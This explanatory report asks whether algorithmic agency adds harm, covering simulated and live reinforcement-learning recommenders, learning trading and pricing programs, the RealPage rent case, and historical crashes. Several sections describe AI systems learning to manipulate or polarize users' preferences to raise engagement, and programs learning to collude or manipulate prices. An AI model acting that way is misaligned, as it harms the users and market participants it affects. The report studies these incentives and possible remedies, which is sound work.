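For feeds, the most direct way to find out whether agency itself adds harm is to keep the recommender's objective and change how far ahead it plans. Researchers who gave feeds a new objective did not change the feeds' planning. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning make the test possible because they can plan further ahead than ordinary feed rankers.

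### How a planner can gain by changing the user

Imagine a recommender that shows one item at a time and tries to get as many clicks as possible. The user starts out curious and clicks on item A with probability 0.6 and on item B with probability 0.5. But seeing B once makes the user hooked, and a hooked user clicks on B with probability 0.9.

A short-sighted recommender picks whichever item is more likely to get a click now. It shows A every time, for an expected 5 × 0.6 = 3.0 clicks over five steps. A planner shows B first, which lowers the expected clicks at that step from 0.6 to 0.5 but raises the five-step total to 0.5 + 4 × 0.9 = 4.1. The objective is clicks in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from planning.

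The planner's choice depends on the discount factor γ, which sets how much later clicks count. If the user keeps coming back indefinitely, showing B pays when:

0.5 + 0.9 × (γ + γ² + …) > 0.6 × (1 + γ + γ² + …)

This simplifies to γ > 0.25, and the threshold for five steps is almost the same. A planner that gives the next click even a third as much weight as the present one will therefore hook the user.

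The choice also depends on how easily the user changes. If seeing B raised the chance of a later click on B to only 0.62, showing B five times would yield an expected 2.98 clicks, and the planner would show A, as the short-sighted system does.

These numbers don't measure whether the user is worse off, because they would be the same whether B were a gambling stream or a series of piano lessons.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call the planner's strategy "user tampering". Their diagram shows the paths by which a recommendation can raise later rewards. One runs through the system's record of past clicks, which is how designers intend it to learn. Another runs through the user's opinions, which the system does not observe but affect later clicks. If the recommender can raise its expected reward by influencing those opinions, it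 could learn to tamper.

Kasirzadeh and Evans compare a system's policy with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on what users want. If the two ever differ, they say the system is exploiting user tampering. This definition covers harmless influence as well as harmful influence, so it would count the piano lessons too.

### How a short-sighted system can acquire the incentive

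Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, found that the training setup can bring the problem back even when a recommender is rewarded only for the next click.

In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point at the next step. An agent that optimizes for future reward should cooperate, while one that optimizes only for present reward (γ = 0) should defect. With ordinary training, the agents with γ = 0 defected as intended.

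Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of an agent at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though each agent's own training still counted only the immediate reward. Agents that had cooperated earlier had better scores by the next selection, so they were less likely to be replaced.

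This happened even when selection took place after every step. A copy that is cooperating now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to be receiving the reward for that earlier cooperation at selection.

Some agents acquired the incentive without any selection. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, again with γ = 0. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time. It tended to repeat its last action, so its value estimate for cooperating included the points it had earned by cooperating one step earlier.

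Cooperation is harmless in this game. It stands for any action, such as showing item B, that gives up reward now to change later conditions.

A simulated news site came closer to a real feed. The recommender learned to predict which article a user would click. Showing an article raised the user's interest in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. When systems of equal accuracy were compared, it caused more change than ordinary training only if they were right more than 60 percent of the time, and less change below that level.

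Population-based training resembles the practice of keeping whichever version of a ranker produces the most engagement over several months. The simulation doesn't show that any platform has created the incentive this way.

### What planners did to simulated users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a planner and a short-sighted recommender with the same learning algorithm and the same simulated users. Users with particular preferences chose less randomly, which made it easier to give them items they would engage with. The planner moved users strongly toward those preferences and reached an engagement score of 7.49. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less, and scored 5.71.

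To judge these changes, Carroll and colleagues scored the items users had chosen against the preferences the users started with and against those they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations. Both scores will be low if the items suit users only after the recommender has changed their preferences. The short-sighted system scored 1.99 and 2.01, while the planner scored −0.08 and −1.09.

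The researchers added the three scores together and trained new versions of both systems to maximize the total:

| Objective in training | Short-sighted: engagement | Short-sighted: total | Planner: engagement | Planner: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | 5.71 | 9.69 | 7.49 | 6.33 |
| Total of all three scores | 6.20 | 12.90 | 5.28 | 16.05 |

Planning lowered the total by 3.36 under the engagement objective and raised it by 3.15 under the other. In this simulation, agency added harm when the objective was held fixed, but only under the worse objective. The result in the second row is partly a matter of definition, since the researchers judged those systems by the same total they had trained them to maximize, and a planner should be better at reaching its target. For the same reason, planning should make a good objective work better.

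Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that recommends 30 posts from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources to a user. Each time a left-wing or right-wing user saw a post from the opposing side, the user became more likely to click on posts from their own side. They based this rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization.

For left-wing users, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked and the second quarter showing mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked. In the second half, it showed them left-wing posts, which they had become more eager to click. It followed the same pattern for right-wing users, with left-wing and right-wing posts swapped. Centrists' preferences did not respond to its choices, and it showed them what they already liked. The same three phases appeared with left- and right-wing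 users who were not part of its training.

A much cruder method earned a similar number of clicks by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept producing the polarizing strategy even though a safer one earned about as many clicks. The result also suggests that a company in this situation could give up the harmful strategy and lose few clicks.

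#### The objection that simulated users are built to change

In each of these simulations, the researchers decided in advance that recommendations would change users. Krueger and colleagues write that the shift in their news simulation occurs "by construction". Carroll and colleagues chose a setup in which a planner would act on its incentive, and they note that not every real setting will be like that.

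We therefore can't learn from the simulations how easily real people change. Kasirzadeh and Evans allowed a user's chance of clicking on like-minded posts to rise from 0.4 to as much as 0.75 within 30 recommendations. The feed experiments on X and Meta's platforms found little or no change in political attitudes, though viewing habits may change more easily.

The simulations do show that standard training methods can find and use a way of changing users even when no one has programmed them to look for one. Small changes may be enough if the system plans far enough ahead. In the example with items A and B, showing B gets more clicks than showing A over five steps only if a hooked user clicks on B with a probability above 0.625. Over 50 steps, the probability only has to be above about 0.602.

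### Planning recommenders on real platforms

Several companies have put recommenders trained by reinforcement learning into live products. Rawat's *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reviews three of the systems in the table. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes the other, a YouTube ranker called SlateQ.

| System | How far it looks ahead | Live result | Compared with |
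|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, nominating videos | 4 to 10 hours | Watch time up 0.85% | The previous version of the same system |
| YouTube, ranking videos (SlateQ) | Up to a set number of days | More engagement time per session | A short-sighted ranker |
| Facebook, sending notifications | Past the immediate response | More activity and meaningful interactions | A system trained by ordinary prediction |
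| Taobao, promoting new products | Days, with γ = 0.5 per day | Page views of new products up 8.67% | Ranking by predicted clicks |

A recommender trained by reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily plan around a user. The system at Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, tracked each product's sales and views and planned for the product's future. It had no record of an individual user's changing tastes to use in planning.

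The best-known example is the YouTube system that nominates a short list of videos, from which a separate model chooses what to show. It learned from the logs of earlier recommenders, which had shown some videos far more often than others. To correct for this, its engineers weighted each logged choice by the new system's probability of showing the video divided by the old system's. If the new system was three times as likely to show a video, that example counted triple.

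This correction nearly tripled the nominations of videos from outside the historically top ranks. The 0.85 percent gain in watch time came from a further correction, which accounted for YouTube showing several videos at once. Rawat points out that the engineers did not report a test with a different discount factor, so the gain may have had little to do with planning.

The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019) gave a more alarming account, calling the system "a kind of long-term addiction machine". It quoted a talk in which Minmin Chen, a Google researcher, said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state". A YouTube spokesman confirmed that the company used reinforcement learning but said the purpose was to make recommendations more accurate by reducing a bias toward popular videos.

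The published tests fit the spokesman's explanation better, because they measured which videos the system nominated and how long people watched, not whether anyone's tastes had changed. Chen's remark is still good evidence that at least one of the researchers thought the system could change users.

The same article describes how Caleb Cain was drawn into far-right politics through YouTube. His case is weak evidence about planning because the new system seems to have launched after his views had changed. According to the article, his transformation was complete by November 2016, and in February 2019 Chen called the system YouTube's most successful launch in two years.

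#### Recommenders built like language models

Since 2025, companies have been replacing parts of the older ranking process with models that generate recommendations much as a language model generates words. *PLUM* (2025) describes adapting pretrained language models to recommend videos on YouTube. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has published more results from live use.

*OneRec* (2025) reports that Kuaishou's generative recommender raised total watch time by 1.21 percent, and by 1.68 percent after further training on preferences. In the later *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the generative model alone increased time spent in the company's two main apps by only 0.01 and 0.06 percent. When engineers also used a reward model to score its suggestions and choose among them, the gains rose to 0.54 and 1.24 percent, so most of the improvement in that test came from selecting more strongly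 for high reward scores.

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a test that sent all of a small group's requests to the next version of the model. As a side effect, views of videos without an established audience fell by 44.7 percent in one app and 36.7 percent in the other. That could hurt new creators, even if viewers enjoyed what they saw. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) later added a separate component for such videos, with its own quota. In a seven-day test at Kwai Brazil, the company's measure for new videos rose by 2.09 percent and usage time rose by 0.37 percent.

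The newest systems also do some reasoning before they recommend. The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a "Fast-Slow Thinking" design that increased revenue in a ten-day test in part of Kuaishou's local-services section. But longer reasoning is not enough to raise a system's grade for planning, because a model can reason at length about what a user wants now without accounting for how its choice will affect that user next month.

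Other recent recommenders do plan explicitly, at least within a single session. *RecoMind* (2025) argues that short-sighted recommenders can become repetitive and narrow, and reports that a planner increased engagement on a video streaming platform. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) found that a planner had the highest estimated long-term value in tests on logged data. Both the planner and a simpler system trained only on positive interactions were less likely to pick items with poor long-term results than a system trained to predict the next interaction. If planners make feeds less repetitive, some users may be better off with them.

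### Has a planner changed real users more?

These live tests don't show whether a planning recommender changes real users more than a short-sighted one does, because they measured engagement and revenue, not what users wanted or believed before and after. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that researchers had yet to measure how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

SlateQ comes closest to the right comparison. YouTube's existing ranker combined several predictions, including how much immediate engagement a video would produce. For a small share of users, the engineers replaced that prediction with an estimate of long-term engagement and kept the other predictions, the network design and the inputs the same. The new estimate was the immediate engagement plus the expected value of the user's next visit, with later visits counting for less. Over three weeks, these users had sessions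 with significantly more engagement time than users with the existing ranker.

This is good evidence that planning can increase engagement on a real platform. The planner may have done this by changing users or in other ways. For example, it could have picked the first episode of a series over a single video because people who like series tend to return for the next episode.

*Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) has an example in which planning pays even though nobody's tastes change. There are two equally common types of user and two categories of content, and users leave the first time they dislike something:

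| | Chance that type 1 likes it | Chance that type 2 likes it | Average chance | Expected successful recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.525 | 9.6 |
| Category 2 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 4.0 |

A short-sighted system always recommends category 2, because that category has the better average chance of success. A planner recommends category 1. It loses most type 2 users almost immediately, but type 1 users stay for an average of 19 successful recommendations, more than making up for the loss. The planner does better by selecting which users stay. An outsider who saw only its higher engagement or more uniform audience might wrongly conclude that it had changed people's tastes.

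Real recommenders can have lasting effects through retraining alone. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomized experiment in which a temporary campaign to promote social good changed users' behavior. The recommender learned from the new behavior, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The experiment supports the idea of a feedback loop between users and software, but it did not compare a planner with a short-sighted system.

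A platform could run such a comparison by randomly assigning users to a planner or a short-sighted ranker for several months, with both optimizing the same measure of engagement. It could then show both groups the same varied selection of posts and compare what they choose and what they say they want. If the planner had only been better at matching posts to people, the two groups should respond alike. A survey of well-being and political attitudes would help establish whether any difference was harmful.

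### Proposed remedies

A company could limit the planning by rewarding only immediate reactions, or by counting later ones for just a few hours. YouTube's system had a horizon of 4 to 10 hours, so it got no direct reward for changing someone's tastes in a way that increased engagement only a month later. The company would give up some engagement, and the results from Krueger and colleagues show that it would also have to check how it selects its models. Even a recommender with a short horizon can change users by accident.

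Krueger and colleagues tried rotating several recommenders among different groups of users. If one recommender hooks a user, another gets the extra clicks, so the first gains nothing from hooking them. Rotation brought cooperation close to its normal level in most of their simple tests, but it did not work well in the news simulation.

**One option is to penalize changes in preferences.** Carroll and colleagues did this by adding the two other scores to the objective. Their planner's engagement fell by 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28, below the short-sighted system's 5.71. A company would have to estimate preferences from past behavior, but the penalty still worked in the simulation when the researchers did this. Deciding which changes to allow is harder. Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations to approximate how people would change naturally, and they acknowledge that the penalty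 would also discourage some harmless changes.

**Rewarding the system according to the user's original opinions** runs into a similar problem. This repair, discussed earlier, counts the clicks that a model of those opinions predicts. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of someone who becomes interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the feed. A recommender that still relied on the old model would show that person too little political news. They also warn against borrowing other fixes designed for systems that tamper with their own reward function. Several of these require that the data a system learns from contain no information about the user's hidden preferences, but a recommender needs that information to do its job.

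Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest combining several models, each representing a different group, such as users, creators or society at large. Planning ahead could be limited to the models for creators and society, and left out of the one that predicts what users will engage with. They propose this as a research direction and did not test it.

**Let users protect themselves.** *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) analyzes a mathematical model of people who click less and less to keep their opinions from drifting. The strategy works in the long run, and those who care most about keeping their original views end up better off. But they see less of the content they enjoy, and eventually they stop clicking altogether.

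## Keep the objective and add learning: trading algorithms that learn to collude

Trading programs allow another test of agency. Their objective is ordinary profit, and people can either write the rules for earning it or let the program find its own. The sell program in the Flash Crash followed a rule that people had chosen. Economists have simulated programs that learn by trial and reward, and many of these end up colluding without being instructed to, which means they compete less hard with each other and earn more than they would in a competitive market. If the harm comes from letting the program decide how to earn a profit, the trait responsible is underspecification.

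This test doesn't fully rule out the objective as the cause, because pursuing profit serves a firm better than it serves the firm's customers. But a program that seeks profit by fixed, competitive rules has the same objective and does not collude, and the main difference between it and the algorithms that do is that they learn.

### How Q-learning works

Most of this research uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation, or state, and a column for each action. Each cell contains an estimate of the total profit to expect from taking that action in that state and choosing well afterwards. The program then repeats four steps:

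1. It finds the row for the current state.
2. It usually takes the action with the highest value in that row, but sometimes picks one at random to see what happens.
3. It observes its profit and the new state.
4. It updates the one cell it has just used.

The update is a weighted average:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + γ × best value in the new state)

The learning rate α sets how much the latest experience counts, and γ is the discount factor, as before. Suppose a cell contains 100, the action earns 6, and the best value in the new state is 120. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.95, the new value is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (6 + 114) = 102. The program makes fewer random choices over time and settles into a fixed pattern.

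In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let such programs set prices for rival firms in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate and started with no information about the market. In the main experiment, two identical firms repeatedly set prices at the same time until their behavior stabilized. Prices usually ended up somewhat below what a monopolist would charge but well above the competitive level. Collusion weakened with more firms but remained substantial with three or four.

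Each program treats its rival as part of its surroundings. It lowers the value its table assigns to a price cut if the rival tends to respond with a cut of its own, and raises the value of a high price if the rival tends to price high in response. Two programs can both learn to keep prices high this way, with each updating only its own table.

### Punishment or failure to learn

Calvano and colleagues argue that high prices alone don't prove collusion. To economists, collusion is a scheme in which firms keep prices high because any firm that undercuts the others can expect them to retaliate. The programs had learned such a scheme. After a price cut, they charged less for a limited time and then gradually returned to the old prices. This pattern is usually called "punishment," though the term doesn't imply a motive.

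An invented example shows why punishment works. Two shops each earn $15 a day when both charge a high price and $10 a day when both charge a low one. A shop that cuts its price alone earns $20 that day. If its rival then cuts too, and both charge the low price for two days before going back up, the first shop gains $5 at once and loses $5 on each of the next two days. With γ at 0.95, those losses are worth 5 × 0.95 + 5 × 0.95² = $9.26, so the cut pays off only if γ is below about 0.62. This kind of collusion therefore requires some planning as well as the freedom to choose prices.

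Two programs can also keep prices high because neither has learned that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues cite an earlier study by the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak, in which programs with no memory and no regard for future profit restricted their output even more than other programs did. Programs like these can't punish a rival, so they had probably failed to learn. As *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains, researchers call collusion "genuine" if punishment sustains it and "spurious" if the programs have only failed to find a profitable price cut.

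### Learning to trade less

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, moved the experiment to a simulated financial market. Two trading programs know what an asset will be worth at the end of each period. They can trade with three other kinds of participant:

- Noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as a need for cash.
- Price-watching investors buy more when the price is below its usual level and sell when it is above, without trying to learn the asset's true value.
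- A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of the programs' and noise traders' orders, but not who sent them.

Heavy trading by either program lowers the other's profit, because every order moves the price against both. If the asset is worth $1 more than usual and each share the programs buy raises the price by one cent, the paper's formulas give the first two rows below. The third row follows from the same assumptions.

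| What the programs do | Shares each buys | Rise in price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 33.3 | 66.7 cents | $11.11 |
| Both hold back, like a cartel | 25 | 50 cents | $12.50 |
| One holds back and the other takes advantage | 25 and 37.5 | 62.5 cents | $9.38 and $14.06 |

Holding back is profitable only if the other program does the same. Neither program can see the other's orders, but each can see the last price and the asset's last value. Dou and colleagues found that the programs reached collusive profits in one of two ways, depending largely on how much the noise traders bought and sold.

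**When noise is low, the programs learn to punish aggressive trading.** The last price then shows whether someone traded aggressively. Early in training, aggressive orders look best because the other program is still choosing at random. Once both trade aggressively, profits fall, which lowers the values of aggressive orders in both tables. Eventually, smaller orders look better after a moderate price move. They keep the next move moderate too, so the pattern reinforces itself. After a large price move, both programs return to trading aggressively for a while.

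To check this, Dou and colleagues added unexpected noise orders to the market. Adding 0.25 percent of a program's average order had no effect on later trading. Adding 2.5, 11.5 or 15 percent set off aggressive trading of about the same intensity in the next period, and some weaker punishment in the period after that. When the researchers kept the programs' objective the same but removed the last price from their tables, collusion disappeared.

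**When noise is high, the programs stop placing aggressive orders too soon.** Suppose a cautious order always earns 8, while an aggressive one earns either 110 or −90 with equal probability, for an average of 10. The program starts with the correct values and, for simplicity, counts only immediate profit. With α at 0.1, a single loss reduces the value of the aggressive order from 10 to 0. The cautious order now has the higher value, so the program rarely places the aggressive one again and the underestimate remains. A gain would instead raise the value to 20, but the program would then keep placing aggressive orders and soon correct the overestimate. If both programs underestimate aggressive orders, both trade less and earn more than they would in competition.

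| | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|
| What Dou and colleagues call it | "Artificial intelligence" | "Artificial stupidity" |
| If researchers force one program to trade more | Both trade aggressively in the next period | The other does not respond |
| If noise increases | Less collusion | More collusion |
| If later profits count for more | More collusion | Little change |

Collusion is weaker at middle levels of noise. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, says that it does not occur there, although the original paper reports some extra profit at every level. When the price-watching investors have little influence, the market maker focuses on estimating the asset's true value, and the price no longer reveals enough for punishment to work. The programs then collude only by the second route, even if noise is low.

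In the main low-noise experiment, the programs gained about 75 percent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have earned, which put their profits about 10 percent above the competitive level. Each program earned about 54 units per period, almost all of it from the price-watching investors. About 49 of those units came from knowing the asset's value and only about 5 from collusion. Collusion also made the market less liquid and its prices less accurate.

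The last row of the table is the most relevant to agency. At low noise, planning increased the harm while the objective stayed the same, as the strongest claim about agency predicts. At high noise, the harm came from poor learning, so a more capable program might cause less harm.

Goldstein also describes a follow-up study in which programs that could plan further ahead learned to manipulate prices. When the asset's value rose, they pushed the price up further and then sold to trend-following traders. The simpler Q-learning programs did not do this. This further supports the strongest claim, though the researchers had put trend-followers in the market for the programs to exploit.

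### Can it happen outside a simulation?

The programs need a lot of practice. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that theirs needed hundreds of thousands of periods, and Dou and colleagues report between 20 million and 50 billion. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested a more modern algorithm on the pricing problem. It uses neural networks, so each experience also changes its estimates for similar prices, whereas Q-learning updates one table entry at a time. It could learn to collude within about 50,000 periods. In 36 percent of the simulations, punishment made undercutting unprofitable. In the rest, a program could typically gain only a few hundredths of a percent by undercutting.

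| Study | Periods needed | At one period per hour | At one period per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frick | 50,000 | 6 years | 14 hours |
| Calvano and colleagues | About 1 million | 114 years | 12 days |
| Dou and colleagues | 20 million to 50 billion | 2,300 to 5.7 million years | 8 months to 1,600 years |

An hour is a reasonable guess for a shop or a gas station, which has to wait for customers to react. Trading is faster, but in the model by Dou and colleagues, the program's profit is known only after an asset expires, and few real contracts expire every second.

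Dou and colleagues reply that firms already train trading programs in simulated markets before using them in real ones. That would solve the problem of time, but programs that learn to collude in a simulation may not continue to do so in a real market. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, describes a study in which collusion broke down when programs left the environment they had trained in. Goldstein argues that simulated results should carry over because programs, unlike people, don't know that they are in an experiment. This rules out one source of error, but a real market can still differ from the simulated one.

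Whether pricing programs learn to collude depends on their settings. The same review reports that Q-learning programs did not collude if they kept experimenting enough, and that there is little evidence of firms using Q-learning to set prices. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) studied two programs that changed their prices at separate, random moments. Spurious collusion among programs without memory disappeared when they rarely changed prices at the same time. Collusion was much more robust among programs that could see the rival's current price, and programs that saw only the rival's average price fell in between.

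Many studies also give all the programs the same settings. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) calls this "highly unrealistic", although its own results suggest that differences between programs can increase collusion. In the March 2025 version of their paper, Dou and colleagues say that identical algorithms help collusion but aren't necessary for it, and that real firms may end up with similar software because they build on the same underlying models. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that such programs may make the same errors, whereas a market's ability to cope well with naive traders depends on their errors being independent. If similarity sustains the collusion, part of the harm comes from how the programs interact.

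*Collusion that is only slow learning.* Calvano and colleagues note that firms would soon drop a program that was bad at making money. Dou and colleagues reply that if one firm upgraded its software, its rivals would have to upgrade too, until nobody made much profit, so firms may prefer to keep simple programs. This reply is weak because the first firm to upgrade would still gain until the others caught up.

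The programs' apparent punishment of price cuts may not be real punishment. According to Conjeaud and colleagues, one study found that programs "punish" price increases too, and another found that more advanced programs outperformed Q-learning without colluding. Frick's result is the best answer to these objections so far, because it shows that a more advanced learner can also collude and that undercutting is often in fact unprofitable.

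Brown (2025), in a Bloomberg Law column titled *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling trading behavior "collusion" when there is no agreement or intent. The objection matters for the law and for blame, but it matters less to the other traders, who get the same worse prices whatever the behavior is called.

### Evidence from real markets

Nobody appears to have documented collusion among learning programs in a real financial market. Goldstein explains that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. Dou and colleagues report a claim by Gensler, then chair of the SEC, that machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input, but give no evidence for it.

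The closest evidence comes from German gas stations. Frick describes a study by Assad and others, which found that average margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors also adopted pricing software, but did not change significantly when only one station did. The rise took about two years. This pattern suggests that the programs affected one another, though it doesn't show that they had learned to punish price cuts. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) points out that firms in such studies may adopt better pricing models and learning programs at the same time, which makes it hard to tell their effects apart.

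### The rent-setting software

The rent-setting algorithm that Chan and colleagues cite is a better-known case. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords each day (Associated Press, *New limits for a rent algorithm that prosecutors say let landlords drive up prices*, 2025). The US Department of Justice sued the company in August 2024. According to the complaint, quoted by Common Dreams, competing landlords agreed to share private information about their rents and lease terms, which RealPage used to train and run the software. The complaint also described features designed to limit rent decreases (National Mortgage Professional, *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, 2025).

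A related settlement with the landlord Willow Bridge shows the government's concerns in more detail. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) covers private data on signed rents, discounts, vacancies, applications and lease expirations, as well as the settings landlords chose in their pricing software. It applies to data that landlords exchange in phone calls, emails and meetings as well as through software. It also bars Willow Bridge from attending RealPage's user groups and from using outside software that rewards it for accepting a recommended rent.

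RealPage settled on November 24, 2025, without a trial, damages or an admission of wrongdoing. ProPublica reports that the company agreed to stop offering software that uses private data shared among landlords, and to stop collecting such data through market surveys. The terms would last seven years, or four if the government saw no further need for them, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The deal needed a judge's approval, and the Willow Bridge document, filed in July 2026, was worded as if a judge had not yet given it.

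Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, an antitrust advocacy group, called the settlement a sham, saying landlords could still fix prices using public data. The law firm Taft told landlords in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that they could carry on mostly as before.

Since there was no trial, no court decided whether the software had raised rents, or by how much. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, cites some evidence that pricing software makes rents follow the market more closely, which can mean lower rents in a downturn. Chan and colleagues wrote that the algorithm "might have" contributed to higher rents, and that wording is still about right.

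The software's agency looks limited next to that of the simulated traders:

| Trait | Simulated trading program | Rent-setting software |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Medium: people listed the possible order sizes, and the program learned when to use each | Unknown: it learned from landlords' data, but the code is not public |
| Directness of impact | Medium: it traded without approval, but only in a simulation | Low to medium: it recommended rents, and landlords decided whether to accept them |
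| Goal-directedness | High: after training, it nearly always chose the action with the highest estimated profit | Unknown |
| Long-term planning | Medium: it took later profits into account | Unknown |

The case is better evidence of an arrangement between people than of algorithms learning to collude. The government sued the landlords under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. The simulated traders had no agreement, and Conjeaud and colleagues note that legal scholars have questioned whether the act covers programs that learn to collude by themselves. In the government's account, landlords chose to share their data, RealPage chose to pool it, and someone designed the features that kept rents from falling. RealPage could have done much of this with a simple formula.

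The software may still have made the arrangement easier to run, because it could turn data from many buildings into a daily recommendation. If landlords keep using it without their competitors' private data, researchers could compare rents in buildings that use it with rents in similar buildings that never did. If rents in the first group fell relative to the second, that would suggest the shared data had been keeping rents up.

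## Look for the same harm without the algorithm

If a harm also occurs without an algorithm, the algorithm's agency can't account for all of it. Landlords could tell each other what rents they charged by phone long before they could buy software for it, and stock prices crashed when people still called out orders on a trading floor. To find out how much the algorithm adds, we need to compare against a similar market or social network in which people or much simpler rules did the same job.

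### May 28, 1962: a crash traded by hand

On Monday, May 28, 1962, the Dow fell 5.7 percent. Brokers filled orders in person on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, and a ticker tape printed the trades for investors elsewhere. The SEC's *The Market Break of May 1962* (1963) describes how the tape fell behind. At 2 p.m. the tape showed the Dow at 598.06, but trades on the floor had already taken it to 591.25. At 1 p.m. the next day, the tape showed the Dow down 13.61 points from the opening, but the Dow was up 7.72.

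Stop-loss orders, which are simple algorithms even when people carry them out, made the fall worse, as they did in 2010. Each drop in price set off more stop orders, which pushed the price down further. A specialist at the exchange, a trader responsible for keeping the market in particular shares orderly, testified that stop orders "as much as anything, were responsible for the decline". They made up 8.4 percent of the public's sell orders that Monday, and another 70.1 percent were orders to sell at the best available price, while most buyers had set a price limit.

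*Back to the Future* (Zweig, 2010), a Wall Street Journal column comparing the crash with the one in 2010, reports that IBM shares fell from $375 to $365 within two minutes. Brunswick, a smaller company, lost about 9 percent in 12 minutes. Specialists as a group bought more shares than they sold that day, but in IBM they were net sellers. Another chapter of the same study (SEC, 1963) found that floor traders, who bought and sold for their own accounts, usually traded in the direction prices were already moving and more often than not destabilized the market.

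The SEC could not identify what set off the crash and found no evidence of manipulation. By Tuesday's close, the Dow had regained about 84 percent of its losses since Friday, and by Thursday it was above Friday's level. People following ordinary incentives and a few simple rules had produced a downward spiral without any software.

### October 19, 1987: selling by a fixed rule

The crash of October 19, 1987 was far larger. The Dow fell 22.6 percent that day. Many large funds were using portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling as prices fall to keep a portfolio above a chosen minimum value. They usually sold stock index futures, which traders in Chicago still bought and sold by hand.

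Suppose a fund follows a simple version of the rule. It has $100 million, wants to keep at least $80 million, and always holds shares worth three times the difference between its total value and that minimum. It starts with $60 million in shares and $40 million in cash. If share prices fall 10 percent, the fund is worth $94 million and holds $54 million in shares, but the rule now allows only 3 × $14 million = $42 million. It has to sell $12 million, more than a fifth of its remaining shares. This works for a single fund, but if many funds do it at once, each one's sales lower prices for the others and force them to sell more.

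Portfolio insurance doesn't explain the whole crash, because share prices also fell sharply that month in countries where few investors used it. Rumor also played a part. According to the magazine *Financial History* (2018), traders feared that the New York Stock Exchange would close. Arbitrageurs stopped buying futures in Chicago because they might be unable to sell the matching shares in New York, and the gap between the two prices grew wider than anyone had seen before. The *Brady Report* (Brady, Cotting and colleagues, 1988), from the presidential task force that investigated the crash, covers stocks, index futures and options together in a chapter titled "One Market".

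The 1987 crash involved algorithms, but they had little agency, so the crash is a low-agency baseline. People had specified how the funds should sell, and the rule did not include any prediction of what would happen if everyone followed it.

### Citigroup's mistyped order

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their dollar value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

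The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the regulator of conduct in UK financial markets, explains why the trader didn't notice. A price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed a value of −58,000,000, close enough to the number the trader expected. A box then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. Limits that nobody could override stopped $248 billion of the order. A final box showed that about $196 billion remained, and the trader clicked "OK".

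After a few more rejections, $189 billion in sell orders reached an execution algorithm set to sell over the rest of the day. The algorithm worked as Citigroup expected. It sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes before the trader found the mistake and canceled the rest. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4 percent below its previous close. The FCA says only that the sales coincided with the drop and does not estimate how much of it they caused. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades.

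The *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, which supervises the firm's financial soundness, calls the typing mistake the immediate cause and blames weak controls for letting it reach the market. Citigroup's New York desk had a limit on total order value that would have canceled this order, but the London desk did not. The PRA had repeatedly criticized the firm's trading controls since 2018. The two regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

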